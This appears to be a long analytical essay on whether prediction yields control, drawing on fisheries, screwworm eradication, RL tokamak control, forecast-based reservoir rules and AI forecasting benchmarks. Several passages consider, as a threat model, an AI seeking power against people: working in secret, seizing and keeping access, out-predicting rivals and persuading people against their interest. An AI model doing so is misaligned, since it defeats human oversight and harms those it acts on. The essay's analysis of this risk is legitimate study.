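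Such successes are rare. Walters reported in 1997 that he had taken part in 25 attempts to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication.

The invented fishery shows why politicians resist. To raise the stock from 300,000 to 500,000 tonnes, the manager could halve the catch to 42,000 tonnes for four years. Fishers would give up 168,000 tonnes in total, then gain 16,000 tonnes a year if the close model is wrong and nothing if it is right. At 16,000 tonnes a year, making up the loss would take more than ten further years. By then some fishers would have gone bankrupt or retired, and the minister who approved the plan would probably have left office.

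A smaller cut would be easier to accept, but managers would learn less from it. The number of young fish that survive can vary severalfold from year to year, and a fishery provides only one such number a year, so small samples are an even bigger problem here than in cloud seeding. Brainard argued for smaller changes when their effects are uncertain, but smaller changes also leave the manager uncertain for longer.

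### Doing without the right model

Even a manager with the correct equations may not be able to forecast with them. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) simulated animal populations with noisy, irregular dynamics. They gave the equations behind each simulation to a standard statistical procedure, which estimated the growth rates and other constants from the data. Its estimates were often far from the true values, and it forecast worse than simple methods that use only patterns in past data, for example by finding the past situations most like the present one and seeing what followed.

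In a chaotic population, a tiny change in the growth rate completely changes the later ups and downs. A nearly correct value can therefore fit a long record as badly as a very wrong one, so the fit doesn't show which value is closer. A different way of fitting the same equations recovers much better values, so the result is partly due to the statistical method used. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* adds that real ecosystems never match the equations exactly, which gives pattern-based methods another advantage.

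These methods also work outside simulations. Quanta Magazine (2015) reports that Sugihara's team used them to predict the 2014 salmon run in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other method did. But a forecast based on past patterns is least reliable when a manager wants to try something new, because the record contains nothing like it.

A manager can even do without forecasts. Boettiger gives the example of a rule that raises the catch slightly when the stock has grown and lowers it slightly when it hasn't. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, can find much better rules of this kind. In 2023 Felipe Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues used it on a simulated fishery with three interacting species. The program made no predictions about the fish, yet its rule was more profitable and more sustainable than catching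 any constant share of the stock.

The program learned this over a huge number of simulated seasons. A real fishery has one season a year, so for now such a program has to train in a simulator. If the simulator is wrong about what happens when people fish less, the program will learn the wrong rule.

### How far ahead can ecologists see?

Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, tried to measure how far ahead ecological forecasts are useful. One case was a community of Baltic Sea plankton kept in a laboratory tank for about eight years and sampled 690 times. The species' numbers could be predicted only 15 to 30 days ahead because they were chaotic. In a simulated chaotic population, forecasts lost nearly all their value within 30 generations, and much sooner when the simulation included chance births and deaths.

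Totals can be easier to predict than their parts. In a simulated community whose species competed and evolved, forecasts of the combined weight of all species stayed accurate for longer than forecasts for a single species, because growth in one species tends to offset decline in a competitor. Including interactions between species can also improve forecasts for individual species, as *Beyond single-species models* found for desert rodents.

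The Ecological Forecasting Initiative, a network of researchers, runs a contest to predict measurements from NEON, a set of ecological monitoring sites across the United States. Freya Olsson and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 contest forecasts from 2023, which covered seven lakes and looked up to 30 days ahead. Only ten of 29 models beat the baseline for water temperature, and six of 15 did for dissolved oxygen, which fish need to breathe. Both are among the easier things to forecast in an ecosystem, because temperature largely follows the weather.

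Not knowing which way an intervention will push the system is worse for someone who wants control. Petchey and colleagues describe simulations by the ecologist Peter Yodzis of lasting changes to food webs, such as adding more of one species. He varied the strength of the links between species within plausible limits, and often couldn't say whether another species would increase or decrease. Later work found that measuring the links more precisely can settle the question, but that larger food webs need greater precision.

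Between 1968 and 1975, wildlife managers in Montana put opossum shrimp into several lakes to feed kokanee salmon, because shrimp had helped kokanee grow in a Canadian lake. The managers missed that currents in the Canadian lake had carried the shrimp up to where the salmon could catch them. The Montana shrimp drifted downstream into Flathead Lake, where they had the opposite effect. They spent the day in deep water, out of the salmon's reach, and rose at night to eat the tiny animals that the salmon lived on. As many as 118,000 kokanee had spawned in a year in one creek above Flathead Lake, but by 1989 only about 50 did. The number of bald eagles that gathered there to eat them fell from 639 in 1981 to 25.

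### Coral bleaching

Forecasters can predict coral bleaching well, but hardly anyone can prevent it. Corals get most of their food from algae living inside them, and expel the algae when the water stays too hot. The corals then turn white and may starve. NOAA uses satellites to track how far the water rises above the normal temperature of the warmest month and for how long. Four weeks at 2°C above that temperature, for example, count as eight "degree heating weeks", enough to make severe bleaching and some deaths likely. NOAA also issues forecasts up to four months ahead.

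During the global coral bleaching that began in 2023, bleaching-level heat reached about 84% of the world's reef area in less than three years. NOAA had to add three levels to the top of its alert scale. In Florida, conservationists used the warnings to move thousands of corals into tanks on land, which preserved some of their genetic variety. Almost all the elkhorn and staghorn corals that stayed on the reefs of the Florida Keys died.

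Local managers can also shade small patches of reef or close them to divers, but they can't cool the ocean. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions would protect most reefs, but that depends on many governments and takes decades to have its full effect. A more accurate bleaching forecast would help managers save a few more corals by moving them into tanks, but it wouldn't lower the water temperature on the reefs.

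### Wiping out the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. People eradicated it from all of North America with very little forecasting, by exploiting a weakness in how it breeds. A female mates only once, according to APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture's animal-health agency. If she mates with a male sterilised with radiation, her eggs don't hatch.

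Suppose an area has W wild females and as many wild males, and the flies would normally multiply by R each generation. If workers release S sterile males, and females choose at random, then

next generation = R × W × W/(W + S)

The flies decline if S is more than (R − 1) times W. With a million wild females and an R of 5, workers need more than 4 million sterile males per generation.

| Generation | Wild females, releasing 9 million sterile males each time | Releasing 3 million |
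|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |

Unlike most pest control, this gets more effective as the pest gets rarer, because each remaining female is more likely to meet a sterile male. But if workers release too few, the flies keep increasing, and the same number of sterile males makes less difference each generation. Reducing R also helps. If ranchers treat enough wounds to halve it, 3 million sterile males are enough. In *A Personal Account of Screwworm Eradication*, Baumhover recalls that the Florida campaign needed ranchers to inspect and treat their animals as well as sterile flies, and that severe weather helped by killing many flies.

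That campaign cleared the south-eastern United States between 1957 and 1959. The next one, in the south-west, relied on feedback. The National Agricultural Library's *Southwestern Ranchers Press for Action* describes how ranchers posted maggots from infested wounds to officials, who used the reports to decide where to release flies and how many. Texas alone had thousands of cases a week in 1962, but only 835 in all of 1967.

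The United States declared itself free of the screwworm fly in 1966, but new flies kept arriving from Mexico, and cases jumped from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 the next year. So the United States and its neighbours pushed the fly south, eliminating it from Guatemala in 1994 and Costa Rica in 2000, according to NC State University. They then held it at the narrow, forested border between Panama and Colombia by releasing sterile flies every week. This barrier cost about $15 million a year, according to Newsroom Panama's *The United States Releases Millions of Flies over Panama Every Week*. Skoda et al. (2025) put the benefit to livestock farmers at $1.3 billion a year or more.

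The screwworm fly broke through containment in 2023. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Mexico and Central America had recorded more than 209,400 infested animals by October 2026. When a calf in Texas became the first U.S. case in June 2026, a USDA official said that all the models had predicted the fly would arrive in 2025, and credited the government's efforts with the delay (APHIS, *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*).

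But the country no longer had enough flies. In KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*, the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, says it needed 400 to 500 million a week, when the only factory in the hemisphere made 100 million. The United States had released 500 million a week at the height of the earlier campaigns, then closed the factories. David Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the programme, blamed overconfidence after its success.

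A second factory, in Mexico, began supplying sterile flies that summer, and American cases fell from 30 in June to four in August. Taylor had warned in July that the number probably wouldn't stay low. By mid-November the total had reached 139 in three states, with 53 new cases that month, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026). At the end of the month, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported that a shortage of sterile flies was still hampering the response. Better forecasts of where the screwworm will go next could help officials decide where to release the flies they have, but the screwworm will keep spreading if there are too few sterile flies to outnumber the wild males.

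## Where has better prediction produced firm control?

Sterile flies held back the screwworm for decades with very little forecasting. Control depended much more on prediction in fusion experiments, at a Californian reservoir, on high-altitude balloons and on a spacecraft's journey to a comet. These are among the best examples supporting the view that intelligence gives control.

### Holding a plasma in shape

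A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to produce energy by nuclear fusion. Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better than round ones, but they are unstable. If one drifts slightly upwards, the forces on it push it higher until it hits the wall.

Engineers have long prevented this with feedback control, but they have to redesign and retune much of the system for each new plasma shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced most of that system with a single neural network. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma close to a target shape. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once, training usually took one to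 three days. They then ran the network on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, without further tuning. The network read 91 magnetic and electrical sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

In one test the plasma was 1.9 times as tall as it was wide, and its vertical drift grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second. An uncorrected error would double every half a millisecond, growing from one millimetre to 26 cm, half the width of the vessel, in about four milliseconds. The network made a correction every tenth of a millisecond, when an error had grown by only 15%, and it typically kept the plasma's edge within 1.6 cm of the target.

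The network also kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have done this too, with far more work. The main gain was therefore that people could design a controller faster.

A controller that works in a simulator can easily fail on a real machine. To prevent this, the researchers varied the plasma's properties between simulated runs and added realistic delays and noise. They also penalised the network for entering states that the simulator was known to model badly, which made the network less likely to exploit the simulator's flaws. One search for ways to stop rain probably exploited flaws in its simulator.

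### Acting before the plasma tears

Feedback is sometimes too slow. In a tearing instability, the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break, heat escapes, and the plasma may collapse suddenly enough to damage the machine. Ordinary controllers detect a tear only after it has begun, which is often too late under the conditions planned for ITER, a giant tokamak under construction in France.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a model that predicts the risk of a tear to train a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Fusion works better at high pressure, but raising the pressure tends to increase the risk. They therefore gave the controller this reward:

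reward = pressure, if the predicted risk is below k

reward = k − risk, otherwise

They tried three values of k, with one run each. With k at 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the run. With k at 0.2, the most cautious setting, it collapsed early. The model could predict the instability 300 milliseconds before the collapse, but the controller's command to reduce the heating had no effect because the heating was already at the minimum the operators allowed. Three runs are too few to show which setting is best.

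Researchers at DIII-D have since combined several such predictors and controllers in a system called PACMAN. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes how it responds to a possible tear. When the predicted risk passes 10%, one microwave source switches to heating the place where the tear would form. A second joins it at 20%, and so on. PACMAN typically repeats its calculations every 20 milliseconds, and in one experiment it predicted a tear about 200 milliseconds ahead, which leaves time for about ten rounds of adjustment (Nuclear News, *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026). In a May 2026 talk, *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein reported reliable predictions more than 500 milliseconds ahead.

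Shutting a plasma down is also risky. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, built a simulator from 311 past shutdowns, only five of which involved the high-performance plasmas they cared about. It could simulate about 10,000 shutdowns a second on one chip, and they used it to plan each real shutdown in advance.

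In the early attempts, an old software fault spoiled the plasma's shape, and then a small error in the gap between plasma and wall led to a collapse. The researchers fixed the fault and added similar gap errors to the simulator. All four shutdowns on the last day succeeded, including two at a current 20% higher, for which they had no shutdown data. The success rate is very uncertain because the experiment had only nine runs in all.

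### Storing water on a forecast

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir north of San Francisco, stores water for dry summers and catches floods in winter. These uses conflict because water saved for summer takes up space that a flood might need. The old rules, which date from 1986 and were updated in 2011 according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, didn't use modern forecasts. If the lake rose above its winter limit, operators had to release water even when no storm was coming. They did so after a storm in December 2012, and then hardly any rain fell in 2013.

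Under the new rules, operators can keep some of that water until a storm appears in the forecast. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* allows them to hold up to 11,650 acre-feet (14 million cubic metres) in the space reserved for floods, using a five-day forecast of river flow. The operators keep full authority over releases.

The amount they can safely hold depends on the forecast and on the river below the dam:

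extra water = safe rate of release × warning time

Releasing 14 million cubic metres in five days takes an average flow of 33 cubic metres per second. With only two days' warning, the average flow would have to be 83, which might itself cause a flood downstream. A longer reliable forecast therefore lets the same dam store more water.

The Corps tried the method under temporary permissions from 2019 and adopted it permanently in October 2025. This was the first change to the flood rules in the dam's 66 years, according to UC San Diego's *New forecast informed decision making tool implemented at Lake Mendocino*. In April 2026 the lake held 84,000 acre-feet. A local water official estimated in The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026) that it would have held less than 68,000 without the forecasts. The difference, about 20 million cubic metres, is nearly 60 times the water produced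 by the best cloud-seeding run in the SNOWIE experiment.

Other reservoirs are adopting the method. Sonoma Water, the local water agency, reports that temporary rules at nearby Lake Sonoma have increased storage by 8%, and it plans a permanent rule change by 2030. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from CW3E, a weather research centre at UC San Diego, describes how the method is used at reservoirs across the western United States and is being assessed nationwide.

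Lake Mendocino is unusually good evidence that forecasts can increase control, because the dam stayed the same. Operators gained more control over the water level from better forecasts and permission to use them. The research programme began in 2014, but the permanent rules granting that permission took another 11 years.

### Steering with the wind

Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, but they could steer by rising or sinking, because winds at different heights often blow in different directions.

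Suppose a balloon has to stay within 50 km of a ground station, and the wind is carrying it east at 10 metres per second. Starting above the station, it will leave the circle in about 83 minutes. If the wind a kilometre higher blows west, the balloon can climb and drift back. If the winds at every height it can reach blow east, even a perfect forecast won't keep it in the circle, though the controller might use the forecast to bring it back sooner.

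Forecasts of these winds contain errors and measurements are sparse. Bellemare and colleagues therefore trained a controller on many plausible versions of past winds, so that it learned to act on both an uncertain forecast and the balloon's own wind measurements (*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, 2020). In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, the controller kept balloons within range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's previous system. Loon says in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it used the method across its fleet. Better navigation didn't make the business profitable, and Loon closed in 2021.

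### A detour to a comet

NASA launched the ISEE-3 spacecraft in 1978 to study the solar wind from an orbit around a balance point between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million km from Earth. The balance is unstable. A small deviation there doubles roughly every 16 days, so one kilometre would grow to about 1,000 km in 160 days. Flight controllers had to correct such deviations to keep the spacecraft in place, but the instability also let them send it somewhere quite different with very little fuel.

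ISEE-3 didn't carry enough fuel to fly directly to Comet Giacobini-Zinner, but Robert Farquhar, the flight director, worked out how to get it there by using the Moon's gravity to change course. The spacecraft left its orbit in June 1982 and flew past the Moon five times. The last pass, in December 1983, was at a height of about 120 km, according to NASA. In September 1985 ISEE-3 became the first spacecraft to visit a comet, passing 7,862 km from Giacobini-Zinner.

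This resembles Ross Hoffman's hope of steering storms with small, early pushes. The approach worked in space because a spacecraft's path depends on few variables, the equations are known very accurately, and little disturbs the path between corrections. The team still needed feedback. It had planned only four of the 15 engine burns, and the others presumably corrected small errors.

ISEE-3 also shows how understanding can provide a new means of control without new machinery. The Moon's gravity had always been available, but someone had to find a route that used it.

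### What the successes have in common

The table compares these four cases with three harder ones from earlier sections. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Fast, accurate measurements | Strong enough lever | Good simulator or many trials | Narrow goal | Nobody working against the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma shape | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lake Mendocino | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
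| Balloons | Partly | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISEE-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hurricanes | Mostly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Northern cod | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Inflation | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since the successful ones meet nearly all the conditions. Smallpox and the screwworm suggest that a well-chosen intervention can make up for the lack of a good simulator. The fusion experiments give more detail because researchers have sometimes weakened one condition at a time.

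Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a controller to work with missing sensors and ran it on the DIII-D tokamak with 33 of 114 magnetic sensors disabled. It kept the plasma's edge within about 3 cm of the target on average, but the conventional controller was more accurate in a simulator. An important point on the plasma's boundary was 6.9 cm off target in a real run, compared with 2.8 cm in the simulator, possibly because the real sensors had a consistent error.

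A consistent error can be worse than a missing sensor. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) simulated ITER in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* and added a fixed error to the reading of the plasma's energy. The controller steered the false reading back towards the target, as a feedback controller should. But if a reading is 10% too high, bringing it to the target leaves the true energy about 9% below the target. Canada's cod managers had a similar problem when they set catches from an inflated count of the fish.

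Even a well-trained controller can't reach a target if the equipment it controls is too weak. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,024 start-ups of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The controller held the desired type of plasma to the end in about 73% of runs with low or medium target currents, but in only 28% of runs with the highest. They believe many of the failed targets were out of reach without extra heating.

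### Which conditions could an AI create?

A capable AI could often build its own simulator. Wang and colleagues built a useful one with data from only 311 shutdowns, though they combined the data with known physics and tested the simulator only slightly outside the data's range. An AI could also install more sensors, or learn to manage with fewer. Neither would give it information that doesn't exist yet, such as whether this year's economic slump will be permanent.

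A superintelligent AI might also find new ways to control a system, as Farquhar did. Degrave and colleagues suggest designing a fusion reactor's shape, sensors, coils and controller together, which could make the plasma easier to control from the start. But someone would still have to build the reactor, and ITER has been under construction for more than a decade.

A controller can sometimes make its own task easier. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded their network only for holding the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This worked because the goal was narrow. A power station would also need the plasma to hold its heat, and a rounder plasma holds heat less well.

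Opponents are harder to remove. Unlike a plasma, people can study their controller and send it false readings. An AI might avoid resistance for a time by working in secret or choosing tasks that nobody minds. But in the cases here, the controllers had people's active help. DIII-D's operators gave PACMAN control of all six microwave sources and set limits on what it could do. An AI acting against people's wishes would have to gain that access itself and keep it after they noticed.

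## How much better than people can AI forecast human affairs?

An AI that wanted to get its way against people would need to predict what voters, officials and rivals would do. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software. They think forecasts of political events have a lot of irreducible error, and that people already make them about as well as possible. They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

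They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks depend as much on fast calculation. They also admit that their prediction is a little vague, because they didn't decide how much to allow for minor human failings such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

### Scoring a probability

Most tests of forecasters use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

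On the eve of the 2026 US midterm elections, a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa's Senate seat. Prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, implied 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)², or 0.23, and the market scored (1 − 0.43)², or 0.32, where lower is better. If he had lost, the superforecasters would have scored 0.27 and the market 0.18.

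Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market, where lower is better. These averages assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. If Turek had lost in Iowa, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk by about three quarters.

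The Brier score also gives a precise meaning to irreducible error. If the best obtainable evidence puts the chance of an event at q and a forecaster says p, her expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Better judgment can remove the error that comes from missing or misreading evidence, but not the error that remains after using the best evidence available. Suppose the best evidence about Iowa justified a probability of 60%. A perfect forecaster would have had an expected score of 0.240 (lower is better), and someone who said 52% would have had 0.246, less than 3% worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of politics is like this. But if somebody could have found evidence that justified 95%, the expected scores would have been 0.05 and 0.23. Their prediction therefore depends on how much useful evidence people are failing to find or use, which nobody can work out from a score.

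### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about the future. Half are "dataset" questions, such as where a share price will be on a certain date. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction websites and are more often about one-off events.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model in an earlier round of ForecastBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By July 2026 several systems had caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. Overall, the differences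 between the superforecasters and the systems from Cassi (p = 0.41), xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16) were small enough to be due to chance.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater, which had already matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2025. Several AI agents research a question separately, and each gives a probability. A supervising agent looks for points on which they disagree and searches for evidence to settle them. Finally, a formula moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to give forecasts that are too close to it, such as 60% when the evidence justifies 85%.

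The evidence on the human side of the comparison is weaker than it looks. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were but accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the company's forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, although research has found that teams do better. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

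### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. In its FutureEval contest, ten professional forecasters and a large number of AI bots answer the same questions, most of which resolve within a few months. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts into one. It also combines the ten professionals' forecasts into one.

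The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means they did equally well. On yes-or-no questions, −20 means roughly that the bots gave the correct answer 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists every season so far:

| Season | Bot team's score | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
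|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear progress for a year and then nearly caught up with the professionals. The professionals' remaining lead in summer 2026 was tiny compared with how much the scores varied from question to question (p = 0.935).

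The best individual forecasters are still people, but their lead over the best bots has shrunk. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Bots also vary widely in quality, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

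### Has AI reached a ceiling?

AI has reached the level of top forecasters, but both sides expected that, so it doesn't show whether AI will stop there. AI scores should now flatten if people are near the irreducible error, and keep improving if people are simply limited by time, attention and memory. Scott Alexander, a blogger who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their prediction a great test case in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). He expects the answer to start becoming clear within a year and be decisive within two.

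If bots clearly beat teams of people on new questions for several seasons in a row, that would refute the prediction. Judging by how much scores varied in spring 2026, FutureEval would need about 100 questions to detect a five-point lead reliably and about 2,600 to detect a one-point lead. The improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 was much too small to show whether the bots were still gaining.

If AI forecasting scores levelled off, the result would be harder to interpret, because AI systems might share a weakness. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that forecasting agents can't read some web pages that people can, and that they sometimes misuse probability or trust their own reasoning too much. A plateau caused by these problems would be little evidence of a limit to forecasting itself. The case for a real ceiling would be much stronger if newer models with better access to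 information also stopped improving, and if combining different forecasters no longer helped.

So far, combining forecasters does help. If two people forecast the same event, the Brier score of their average forecast is

average of their two scores − (difference between their forecasts)² / 4

Two equally accurate forecasters who disagree therefore can't both have reached the limit, because their average beats them both. The gain from averaging depends on how much they disagree. If both score 0.08 and they typically differ by ten percentage points, averaging improves the score by only 0.0025, or 3%. If they differ by 20 points, it improves by 0.01, or more than 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a 3% improvement, since they claimed only that people were near the limit.

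De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, thinks the agents are probably not close to the limit of their accuracy. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans for another. People could have found this information but usually wouldn't, so using it reduces error that only looked irreducible.

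Even if accuracy stopped improving, AI would make good forecasts much cheaper. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. The system's estimate was 7%, compared with 8.8% from Preseen's system and 5–10% from a human superforecaster. Nobody will know for years whether they were right.

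### Making money from forecasts

An AI that could predict events better than everyone else should be able to make money by betting on them. Alexander met a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another founder said his system was beating the stock market by 25%. People whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, so such stories make AI forecasters look better than they are on average.

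A small forecasting advantage could produce even the first result. Suppose a bot repeatedly bets a tenth of its money at even odds on events that have a 55% chance of happening. Its money typically grows by about 0.5% per bet. If each bet settled before the next, the bot would need about 2,200 bets to turn $35 into $2 million, or roughly ten a day for seven months. A person with the same five-point advantage might never find time for that many bets.

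The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat, because multiplying his money by the same factor again would give him more than $100 billion and the easy money on Kalshi was limited. Large bets also move the price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 is selling for 50 cents but is worth 60, and the price rises by a cent for every 1,000 contracts bought. The bot can profitably buy 10,000 contracts at an average of 55 cents, for an expected profit of $500. Having a million dollars to spend wouldn't increase that profit. If a rival bot has already pushed the price up to 55 cents, the expected profit falls to $125, so halving the mispricing removes three quarters of the profit. Alur and colleagues likewise expect that widespread AI forecasting could make markets harder to predict.

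There is also a dispute over whether AI systems forecast for themselves or mostly copy the market. ForecastBench gives many of them the market's price along with the question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests.

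ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Just repeating the price would have scored about 71.

However, the best forecasters may be better than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat it by enough to be significant in a single test (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Others had singled out these two before Dominus ran the numbers, so it is reasonable to look at them separately. On the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered, their average Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market.

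A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market and still add useful information. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 harder questions from a busy prediction market. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. If the price implies 50% and the AI forecasts 70%, a sensible trader might estimate 55% and buy.

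Forecasts could be more accurate than prediction market prices. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports a New York Times analysis of the 2026 midterms, which found that market prices were no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign, though they did better near election day. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were consistently biased in some very important areas. A more capable forecaster could correct such a bias.

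### Predicting the effects of an action

Most of these questions are about what will happen, but someone who wants control also needs to know what would happen if she took a particular action. AI seems to be weaker at this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, though they had no up-to-date measurements.

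A correct conditional forecast can still mislead about cause and effect. An AI might rightly predict that unemployment is more likely to rise if the central bank cuts interest rates. But central banks often cut rates when they expect a slump, so the forecast doesn't show that the cut causes unemployment. One remedy is to forecast the result for every combination of the other relevant factors, then compare cases that differ only in the interest rate. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which an AI could work through quickly but a person would find hopelessly tedious. The method works only if the AI includes the right factors and knows how they interact. At least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

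Causal forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on from there many times to see what difference it makes. Real politics is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but the experiment could show how much accuracy an AI loses when the question is about cause and effect.

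Forecasters also have a poor record on changes with little precedent. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. An AI trying to take power would create a situation at least as unfamiliar.

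### Persuasion

An AI might be able to change people's minds even if it couldn't predict them much better than humans can. In a controlled experiment published in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest, and people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate. They raised a similar objection to *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested how well language models could persuade people. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others they could lose a little, such as a £20 bonus they were persuaded to give to charity, but people often give to charity willingly. A more direct test of their prediction would compare how often an AI and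 a skilled human could talk people into something clearly against their interest, such as giving up a large payment for no good reason.

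## How much does slow feedback hold back AI?

An AI that forecasts an election has to wait for the result to learn whether it was right, no matter how good its forecast is or how fast it thinks. If most important work involves similarly long waits, even a superintelligence would advance slowly.

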